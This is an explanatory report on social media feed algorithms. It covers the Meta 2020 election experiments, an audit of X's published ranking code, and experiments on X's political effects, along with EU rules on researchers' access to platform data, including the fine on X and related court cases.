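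The measures could also have hidden an effect on attitudes. If the ordinary algorithm polarises people by promoting falsehoods, and Meta had suppressed many of them, the control group would have avoided some of the harm the experiment was meant to detect. A dated list of ranking changes would have let the researchers compare the weeks before and after each change. Bagchi and colleagues warned that without such disclosure, a company could improve its algorithm while researchers were watching and reverse the change later. They offered no evidence that Meta had done this to influence the study, and the election was reason enough for the measures.

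### Papers since 2025

The project has continued to publish. An April 2025 paper on the deactivation experiment found that staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, less than smaller experiments had found. The effect of staying off Instagram was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In March 2026 Allcott and colleagues reported on an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed political ads from the feeds of some participants for six weeks before the election, and the researchers detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. They could rule out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations. This is partly because campaigns showed most presidential ads to their own supporters. In addition, 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook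 participants saw were for fundraising, and only 26% were for persuasion.

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* examines networks of accounts that misled people about who was behind them. People who encountered two of the money-making networks differed from other users in their political beliefs and news habits, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what those people were like beforehand.

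*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin et al., 2026) examines sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged. These supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. For three months, the researchers removed most of it from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 volunteers. They found no change in attitudes, even among those who had seen the most.

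In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the research good science but warns against reading too much into it. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from feeds that the emergency measures had already cleaned up. It also counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had flagged it. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those flagged by fact-checkers.

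A broader critique, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, objects that papers within the project define "echo chamber" differently, and that their caveats amount to an admission that the studies can't be replicated in another period or political system. It puts the cost to Meta at a reported $20 million to $25 million. At least one of the experiments can no longer be repeated in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that ending the programme could considerably increase people's exposure to falsehoods.

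## X's feed: published code, missing parts and experiments from outside

X, formerly Twitter, publishes some of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. When it first did so, on 31 March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested that claim by reading the version X released in September 2025. Other researchers have run experiments that changed what real users see, without using the code or X's cooperation. They found political effects, which the experiments on Facebook and Instagram had not.

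### How X assembles the feed

When a user opens the feed, X's software first collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the rest with models of people's interests. One of these models sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities.

The next step is ranking. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in 15 different ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reposting it. The post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

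score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is a predicted probability, and each w is the weight X gives to that reaction. In a file Twitter published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose the model gives post A a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Counting only these two reactions, A scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32 and B scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.227, so A ranks first. If a reply had the same weight as a like, A would score 0.06 and B 0.201, so B would rank first. An auditor who has the formula but not the weights cannot tell which post would rank first.

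The software then adjusts some scores. For a reply by someone the user does not follow, the default settings multiply the score by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of it. Filters, some before ranking and some after, remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, already seen by the user or flagged by X as unsafe. Finally, a mixing step combines the ranked posts with advertisements, suggested accounts to follow and other modules.

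### Tracing the feed back through the code

The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They used AI models to help find definitions and references, and checked every claim about the code themselves. Each trace ended either inside the release or at a "dead-end", meaning a model, service, list or setting that the code needs but the release lacks.

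They also checked whether the feed uses each piece of code, because a release can include code that no longer runs or that belongs to another product. In 2023 some readers of Twitter's code reported that the company was demoting tweets about Ukraine. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics published a correction explaining that the code belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and did not apply to ordinary tweets in the feed.

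The 2025 release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the new feed never calls. These pipelines refer to 36 settings that the release does not define. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether the feed used the pipelines, they would have counted the settings as missing parts of the current system. One setting let posts by verified authors skip a test that other posts from strangers had to pass. Others controlled filters against "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who did not notice that the pipelines were unused could have accused X of practices it had ended.

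Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts that the feed does reach into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from accounts the user does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
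| III. Interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer that comes back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

### The 13 missing parts

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that the feed reaches, where it depends on parts missing from the release. These include both ranking models, the switches that turn whole components on or off, and the product that supplies the feed's video carousel. The release lists 30 ranking weights but sets them all to zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else. Most of the fully visible parts are simple rules, such as the 48-hour limit, while the parts that most affect what people see are missing.

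X has some good reasons to leave parts out of its published code. Competitors could copy its ranking models, and spammers could use detailed filtering rules to evade its filters. But outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is necessary without seeing what X left out.

Auditors can't tell from X's 2025 code how the blue checkmark, which users can buy, affects ranking. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 release no longer contains those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark as an input. The model may have learned to favour paying authors, disfavour them or ignore them. The European Commission's December 2025 fine on X was partly about the checkmark's design, but not about its role in ranking.

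Grok, which X added to the pipeline in 2025, makes the system even harder to inspect. When X switches it on, Grok attaches 13 labels and scores to each post, for things like spam, gore, low quality and "slop". Four filters can remove posts based on those labels. The release contains the filters but doesn't define spam or slop, so an auditor cannot check whether Grok applies the labels more harshly to some groups or opinions. In 2023 Twitter at least published the design of its abuse classifier, though not its learned weights.

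Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would only partly solve this, because a language model may label the same post differently when it runs again. X generates the labels once and stores them. To reconstruct a past decision, an auditor would need the stored labels as well as the model.

### Whether X runs the code it publishes

Nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is the code on its servers. X could change a setting, add a component or give some users a different version without updating the public copy. A convincing test would run the published software on the same posts, user history and settings as the live system and compare the two feeds, but outsiders lack most of those inputs. When Twitter released its code in 2023, it also raised the price of large-scale data access to $500,000 a year. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics said this made the code extremely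 difficult to audit.

The published copy also goes out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. After the first release, the public repository received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, so their count of 13 applies only to the 2025 release. The new ranking model is adapted from Grok, and Musk promised an update with notes every four weeks, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* said the release did not offer the kind of transparency they could use.

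A code auditor has less to read in the new system. The newsletter helloai reported that X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In 2023 a reader could find the line that multiplied a paying author's score by four. Any similar preference in the new system may exist only in the numbers the model has learned, in which case an auditor would have to run the model to find it.

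Later updates filled some of the gaps. The 15 May notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) announced software that outsiders can run from start to finish. On 13 August, X added the ranking weights it uses and its code for filtering posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The article's title says that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the new code, explains that the software reduces a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because some checks on whether a post may appear happen after ranking.

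The weights show which reactions X rewards only if the weights are current. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in 2023 that platforms often adjust such weights, and Twitter had already changed its published table once by then. The new repository's last listed update was on 10 September 2026.

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code, "with no exceptions", after a security review. According to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026), outside reviewers would be able to verify that the published code matched the code on X's servers. That would address the main weakness of every release so far, provided the reviewers could inspect the servers and X's settings and return without warning. But Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency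 had fallen short. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) that by 25 July X had not named any auditors or explained how they would work.

### What the feed promotes

In 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues published Twitter's own study of the algorithmic feed it had introduced in 2016, before the company released any of the feed's code. They found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. Musk had not yet bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the original cause of the imbalance.

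*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the United States in the summer of 2023. Hundreds of volunteers ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, the algorithmic "For You" and the chronological "Following". Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and those from political activists 27% more common. The study that used AI agents to browse X after the 2024 election found much the same political tilt.

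A feed can also promote posts that its users would rather not see. A Stanford-led team asked X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. 404 Media reported that posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes X as mistaking outrage for interest. A user who replies angrily to a politician is shown more posts of the same kind.

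### Re-ranking the feed in the browser

Finding out whether a feed changes anyone's mind takes more than knowing what it contains. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested for such an effect without X's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a volunteer's feed as it arrived, sent it to their server and displayed it in a new order. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

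A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. Before they changed anything, about one post in ten met that threshold.

The experiment ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts to the feeds of another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The researchers did not have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. People in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group, and people in the second saw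 23% more than theirs.

Afterwards the participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both results were only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results and also showed changes in anger and sadness of about 4 to 5 points out of 100. The emotional effects were no longer detectable in the final survey.

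Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts in feeling to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. This gives a sense of scale but does not mean that a week with a different feed undoes three years of hostility. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment ended and do not know how long it lasted. They also studied only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

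The researchers suggest that X could demote hostile posts without much harm to its business, because they found no significant change in how much people used the site. The evidence for this is weaker. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, but it would matter a lot to a company if it were real.

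In this experiment the researchers designed the feed. They showed that ranking can change how people feel about the other party, but they did not measure what X's own algorithm does.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by using a setting available to everyone on the site. They recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov and assigned each of them at random to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one. The experiment could therefore measure two different changes:

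effect of switching on = result for chronological users moved to the algorithm − result for chronological users who stayed

effect of switching off = result for algorithm users moved to the chronological feed − result for algorithm users who stayed

Only switching the algorithm on had a clear effect. The table gives the changes in percentage points. All four in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is.

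| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

To guard against chance results, the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

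Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions about the news. This result is compatible with that of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed feelings about the other party by removing nearly all the hostile posts from people's feeds. That is a much more targeted change than switching between two feeds that both contain such posts.

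X gave the researchers no data, so they mostly had to trust people to use the feed they were paid to use. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers could check this among those who ran the browser extension, where the figure was 89%.

### Why Meta's experiments found no political effect

The apparent conflict with Meta's 2020 test of a chronological feed depends partly on which outcomes are compared. The researchers found no effect on polarisation in either experiment, but their results for other political opinions differed.

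The Meta and X experiments may have produced different results because the platforms differ. X is unusually political, and its algorithm favoured one side, whereas an algorithm that amplifies both sides might have little effect on average opinion. The Meta experiment also took place during a presidential election, when emergency measures altered the ordinary feed, while the X experiment took place in a quieter summer. Length cannot explain the different results, because the Meta experiment lasted three months and the X experiment seven weeks.

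Those differences may well change the size of any effect. But both halves of the X experiment ran on the same platform in the same weeks, and only switching the algorithm on had an effect. Switching it off had none, which matches what Meta's researchers found when they ran the same test. So the direction of the switch can explain the conflict without any difference between the platforms or the years. Nobody has tested whether switching the algorithm on changes people's opinions on Facebook.

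The experiment was precise enough to detect whether switching off reversed the effect of switching on. A full reversal would have moved the index of opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction, but the index moved 0.02 in a conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. This half of the experiment also had three times as many people as the half that tested switching on.

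However, the people in the two halves differed. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and they were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have been to college. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the two groups on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who seek out the chronological setting may want more control over what they read, and may also react differently when switched to an algorithmic feed.

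Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. Their posts would then keep appearing even in a chronological feed, which shows only followed accounts. The team checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had not, while people who switched it off did not unfollow such accounts. The researchers also examined the chronological feeds of a smaller group who ran the browser extension at the end. Among them, people assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed with the chronological setting.

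This explains why switching off an algorithm might do little for people who have used it for years. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook, and so lost the accounts they followed, became less polarised. But in the X study, the researchers did not assign people to follow anyone, so some participants may have changed their opinions first and then followed accounts that matched. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed, switch it off later, and remove the newly followed accounts for half of them.

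### Finding the cause of a skew

The experiments established that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023 and that switching it on changed opinions, but they could not show which part of the system was responsible. Paid checkmarks may have contributed. The code published in March 2023 boosted authors who bought one, so if conservatives were more likely to pay, the feed would have favoured their posts even though no line of code mentioned politics. The skew might equally have come from how X selected posts to rank, or from a ranking model that had learned which posts draw replies.

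Published code shows auditors which mechanisms exist, and so what to ask for. Without X's code, they would not know that the checkmark was an input to the model. Bekavac and Mayer propose asking X how its model scores matched posts with and without the checkmark, which would separate the effect of payment from everything else about the author.

Reading code can also uncover activity that sock puppets cannot detect because it does not change the feed. In the 2025 release, Grok labels posts as leaning left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or score that relies on it. But another part of the code can count how many posts of each kind X shows to a given user and store the totals with that user's ID. This counting is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

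Reading the published code would not have predicted that people would keep following activists the algorithm had introduced them to, or that a week with fewer hostile posts would make them slightly warmer towards their opponents, because those effects depend on how people respond.

The experiments and the published code cannot yet be combined as evidence, because so far they describe different versions of the system. Gauthier and colleagues studied the 2023 feed, Piccardi and colleagues studied the 2024 feed, and Bekavac and Mayer studied the 2025 code, which X has since rewritten. Bekavac and Mayer want X to publish each version of the code as it goes into use, so that researchers can match an experiment to the code running at the time.

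## The European right to platform data and the fine on X

From 2021 Twitter gave thousands of academics free API access to up to 10 million public posts a month. It ended this access in the spring of 2023, under Musk, and offered researchers the same paid plans as businesses. By November researchers had halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) on X. Those who later regained access could not fully make up the lost time, because the posts most important to their work, such as disinformation and hate speech, often disappear within weeks. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which thousands of civil society groups had used to follow public posts on its platforms.

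Both companies had offered this access voluntarily and could withdraw it at any time. In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA now requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. The Commission, which enforces these duties, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, including €40 million for X's treatment of researchers.

### Two routes to the data

Article 40 covers very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are about 25 of them, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. ChatGPT recently joined the list as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services. Researchers can use Article 40 only to study systemic risks, the DSA's term for large-scale harms such as damage to elections, fundamental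 rights or minors.

The article offers two routes, known by their paragraph numbers.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible, such as posts and their view counts | Non-public, such as internal records |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Who may apply | Any researcher who meets the conditions | Only researchers at a research organisation |
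| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On either route, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need the data they request. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most 40(4) applications because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells researchers to consider first whether public data would meet their needs. The 40(4) route opened later because it depended on detailed rules, which the European Commission published in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

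EU law no longer binds the UK, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets UK ministers create a similar right for researchers.

### What X offered researchers

The DSA's duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. At that time, researchers had to buy data from X. For $100 a month they could retrieve 10,000 posts a month, and for $5,000 a month they could retrieve a million. People publish several hundred million posts a day on X. At 300 million a day, the $5,000 plan would cover about one post in 9,000.

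X later told the Commission that researchers could also have requested free access by writing to a general help address. X had never announced this, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew about it. X also argued that paying for research data is common and that grants often cover the cost.

X opened an application form on 9 November 2023, four weeks after the Commission asked how it was complying. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had admitted 12 researchers.

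Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, who call the DSA a censorship law, obtained the decision under subpoena and published it in January 2026 with most of the figures blacked out. The Commission released the 181-page document itself some months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, found one unredacted figure, an acceptance rate of 4.7% as of May 2024. If each of the 12 researchers made one application, X received about 255 applications in total. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* gives a rejection rate of 95.8%. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same set of applications, but by either rate X rejected nearly all of them.

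Three employees reviewed the applications alongside their other work. X sent most rejected applicants a standard email that named a requirement they had failed without explaining how, and X did not read replies. Applicants applied through a Google form, and X had not switched on the option to send them a copy of their answers, so those who later had to supply more detail could not see what they had written. X maintained that it told every rejected applicant which requirement they had failed, and that the DSA did not oblige it to say more.

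Marsh and Seiling sort the Commission's objections into four groups: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, supplied too little data for too short a time, and banned scraping. The Commission found a breach on every point except the length of access. X had given successful applicants about six months, however long they had asked for. It told the Commission that it had extended access for all four researchers who requested more time, though only after the Commission set out its preliminary findings in July 2024.

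The amount of data was harder to judge than the treatment of applicants. X gave approved researchers its $5,000 plan free of charge, which allowed a tenth as many posts as Twitter's old scheme. X replied that one applicant had asked for only 250,000 posts a month and that other platforms set stricter limits. It added that judging companies against their past generosity would discourage them from being generous. This concern is reasonable, but the law ties access to what a project needs, and a single limit does not account for differences between projects. According to the Commission, some researchers had asked for a higher limit, but none had obtained one by the time of the preliminary findings.

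### How the Commission reads Article 40(12)

The longest argument was about the word "solely". Researchers qualify if they use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X read this as requiring every use of the data to serve that purpose directly and exclusively, and rejected applications on that ground. The Commission answered that the word limits what researchers may do with the data, not how broad their project may be.

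Marsh and Seiling illustrate the difference with an American researcher who studies covert influence campaigns by collecting posts about elections in many countries, some of them in the EU. She would not qualify under X's reading, because many of the posts have nothing to do with Europe, but she would under the Commission's, because comparing countries helps explain the risk to European elections. The Commission's reading fits the text better, since research can "contribute" to understanding a European risk without being about Europe alone. It is less clear whether she could also use the data to publish a finding about American elections.

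X's interpretation shaped even the research it approved. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had written a proposal so cautious that X could not refuse it. X still asked three times to confirm that the project would cover misinformation about elections and not misinformation more broadly.

The Commission's other readings were simpler:

- **Cost.** A platform cannot make researchers buy public data when it offers them no free alternative.
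- **Affiliation.** Researchers do not have to belong to an institution. Article 40(4) requires it and 40(12) does not.
- **Location.** The risk has to be in the EU, but the researcher does not.

X defended its location rule by arguing that the DSA covers services offered in the EU and that sending data abroad creates privacy risks. It also denied rejecting anyone merely for being outside the EU, and said that the applications in question had lacked an "EU Nexus". X's own emails undermine that denial. One applicant from outside the EU named his university at the start and answered several rounds of questions over four months before X wrote that it would limit access to organisations located in the EU.

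The application form also asked about board members, shareholders and "indirect" funding. X compared these questions to the disclosures that anti-money-laundering laws require. Two researchers told the Commission they feared X was using the form to find out who funds research in their field. X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate made this fear more plausible.

X's general defence was that it had to guess because the Commission had not yet issued detailed rules. The Commission replied that Article 40 calls for such rules only for the other kinds of access, and that Article 40(12) had bound X directly since August 2023. The article's wording supports the Commission. But researchers had also been unsure about costs and affiliation, and they did not see the Commission's full reasoning until more than two years after the duty began.

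X also challenged the evidence. The Commission had examined four rejections in depth, chosen because X's reasoning looked especially poor. X was right that such a sample cannot show how often X wrongly rejected people. But some of the failings, such as the 2023 charge for data and the rule on location, were X's policies, so they did not depend on the sample.

### Privacy and scraping

X argued that someone posing as a researcher might pass data to a competitor or a hostile government, and that even public posts can be sensitive. People delete posts, courts order others removed, and analyzing millions of posts can reveal things that no single post does.

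The Commission's main answer was that X sells the same data, in the same detail, to anyone who pays. The price of $5,000 a month would not stop a hostile government. X's rejection emails also invited researchers to look at the paid plans, which would make little sense if X considered the applicants dangerous. Only a small share of the rejections mentioned privacy or security.

This shows that X applied its concerns inconsistently, but not that the data are harmless, since selling them may also be a privacy problem. The stronger legal point is that Article 40(12) already addresses the risk, because applicants must describe how they will protect personal data and a platform can reject those who cannot do so. Platforms should also remove or disguise identities where the research allows it. X could have rejected applicants with poor safeguards on these grounds while still giving access to those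 who would protect the data.

Scraping lets researchers collect data that the platform has not selected, but X's terms forbade it without written permission. The Commission objected that X's API cannot show how the recommender system responds to a user, which auditors usually study with sock puppets. Researchers also need to collect data independently to check whether the API's data are complete. The ban hindered research even where X took no action, because university ethics boards were reluctant to approve projects that broke a platform's terms.

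X replied that scrapers can send billions of requests, which strain its servers, and that it would lose customers for its paid API. It said its terms did not ban scraping outright, since anyone could ask for permission, and that no researcher had asked. The Commission found that X had no working process for giving permission for the first months. X also said the Commission was demanding "indiscriminate" access for scrapers, but the demand covered only researchers who meet the conditions in Article 40(12).

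The decision requires X to stop banning those researchers from scraping public data. According to Marsh and Seiling, it also means that the researchers don't need X's permission first, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the law prohibits. X may still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to prove that they qualify. If the decision survives in court, European auditors who study systemic risks in the EU will avoid much of the contract risk that American auditors still face.

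### The court challenge and the action plan

heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports that two groups of X's companies and Musk filed three separate cases against the decision on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the case brought by X.AI Holdings. The company argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that it does not contain. It also objects to being fined for a period before the company existed. If the court agrees on the first point, Article 40(12) will remain in force, but platforms will have more room to interpret it.

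The decision gave X 90 working days to propose fixes for its advertising archive and researcher access. The Commission accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster and better, to supply the data free, and to change its terms so that they no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them.

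The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised on 15 June that the plan as a whole was inadequate because of the audit arrangements, although it considered some of the changes adequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point to gaps in the wording of X's commitments. X will supply "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined "appropriate". Its contracts will no longer forbid scraping, but it has made no promise not to block scrapers by technical means. An auditor might also check only that a form and a fee waiver exist, not whether the data match what users see. Bekavac, who also led the audit of X's code, has found large omissions in the data that Instagram and TikTok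 supply to approved researchers.

The law does not define "publicly accessible" either. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for a broad meaning but accepts that it has limits. Private messages on Facebook fall outside the DSA's rules for very large platforms. It is less clear whether a post shared with a few friends counts as publicly accessible.

The Commission has also opened investigations under Article 40(12) into Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer. The Commission fined X 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings against the company.

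### Suing X in Berlin

Fining a platform does not give researchers its data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin that studies political debate online, went to court to get the data.

DRI first asked X for data in April 2024, to study debate before elections in EU countries. X repeatedly asked questions but made no decision. In January 2025 DRI applied again, to study Germany's federal election the following month, and gave X a week to answer. When X still did not decide, DRI sued with the help of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a group that brings civil rights cases. On 6 February the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to grant unrestricted access to its public data, without hearing X's side first.

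X challenged both the order and the judge, who had spent three months of his legal training at GFF. The court removed him from the case. After a hearing in May, it lifted the order, ruling that the matter was not urgent because DRI had waited too long to sue, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. DRI had received no data, the election was over, and DRI and GFF had to pay the costs. But the court had accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA and that a German court could hear the case.

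When DRI requested data for Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court decided that German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered X to give DRI access through X's API until 30 June, with no limit on the number of posts.

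Jurisdiction was the main obstacle. A claimant in the EU normally has to sue a company in the country where the company is based, which for X means Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive. Torts, which are wrongs committed outside any contract, are an exception. The appeal court treated the refusal of data as a tort, so DRI could sue in its own country. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court also recognised access under Article 40(12) as a right that researchers hold themselves, so they can enforce it without waiting for the Commission to act.

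The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". It also found DRI's data protection plans adequate, noting that X had not said what was wrong with them. It considered that access to public posts from the three months before the vote and the three months after was proportionate to a study of coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference.

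Alvarado Rincón works for DRI, and Ruf and Bering work for GFF, so this account comes from the side that won. DRI's law firm, Hausfeld, calls the judgment final in *Data access under the DSA*. The judgment does not bind other German courts, though they often follow such rulings, and courts in other EU countries may decide differently. The link between the project and a systemic risk was also unusually clear. Researchers studying beauty advertising, or how a feed affects teenagers' sleep, might find it harder to show both the risk and the urgency.

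### Applying for TikTok's internal data

The 40(4) route avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a platform chooses who may study it, but a regulator can be demanding too. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their experience of applying on the first possible day.

The researchers were two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, a subject the Commission was already investigating. They asked for some public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply. They also asked for non-public data, including records of how people reshared videos outside TikTok, the posts users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

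They filed on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its online portal for these applications, and chose to go through the Dutch regulator. The Dutch regulator could only give an opinion, though they had assumed that Dutch law would govern the procedure. Coimisiún na Meán had to make the decision, under Irish law, because TikTok has its European base in Ireland.

The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team had failed five of the seven requirements:

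- They had not proved that they belonged to a research organisation.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data and the time periods they asked for.
- They had not explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when doing so.

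The first failure was the easiest to avoid. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they had sent proof of this in a language that is not official in Ireland. Their security measures were also insufficient, although they met the standard that had been accepted for their research grants.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, partly to test the system. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that someone may contest in court, and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team spread over several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak. The advice is realistic but favours large institutions that have such staff. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept strict checks because the data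 are so sensitive.

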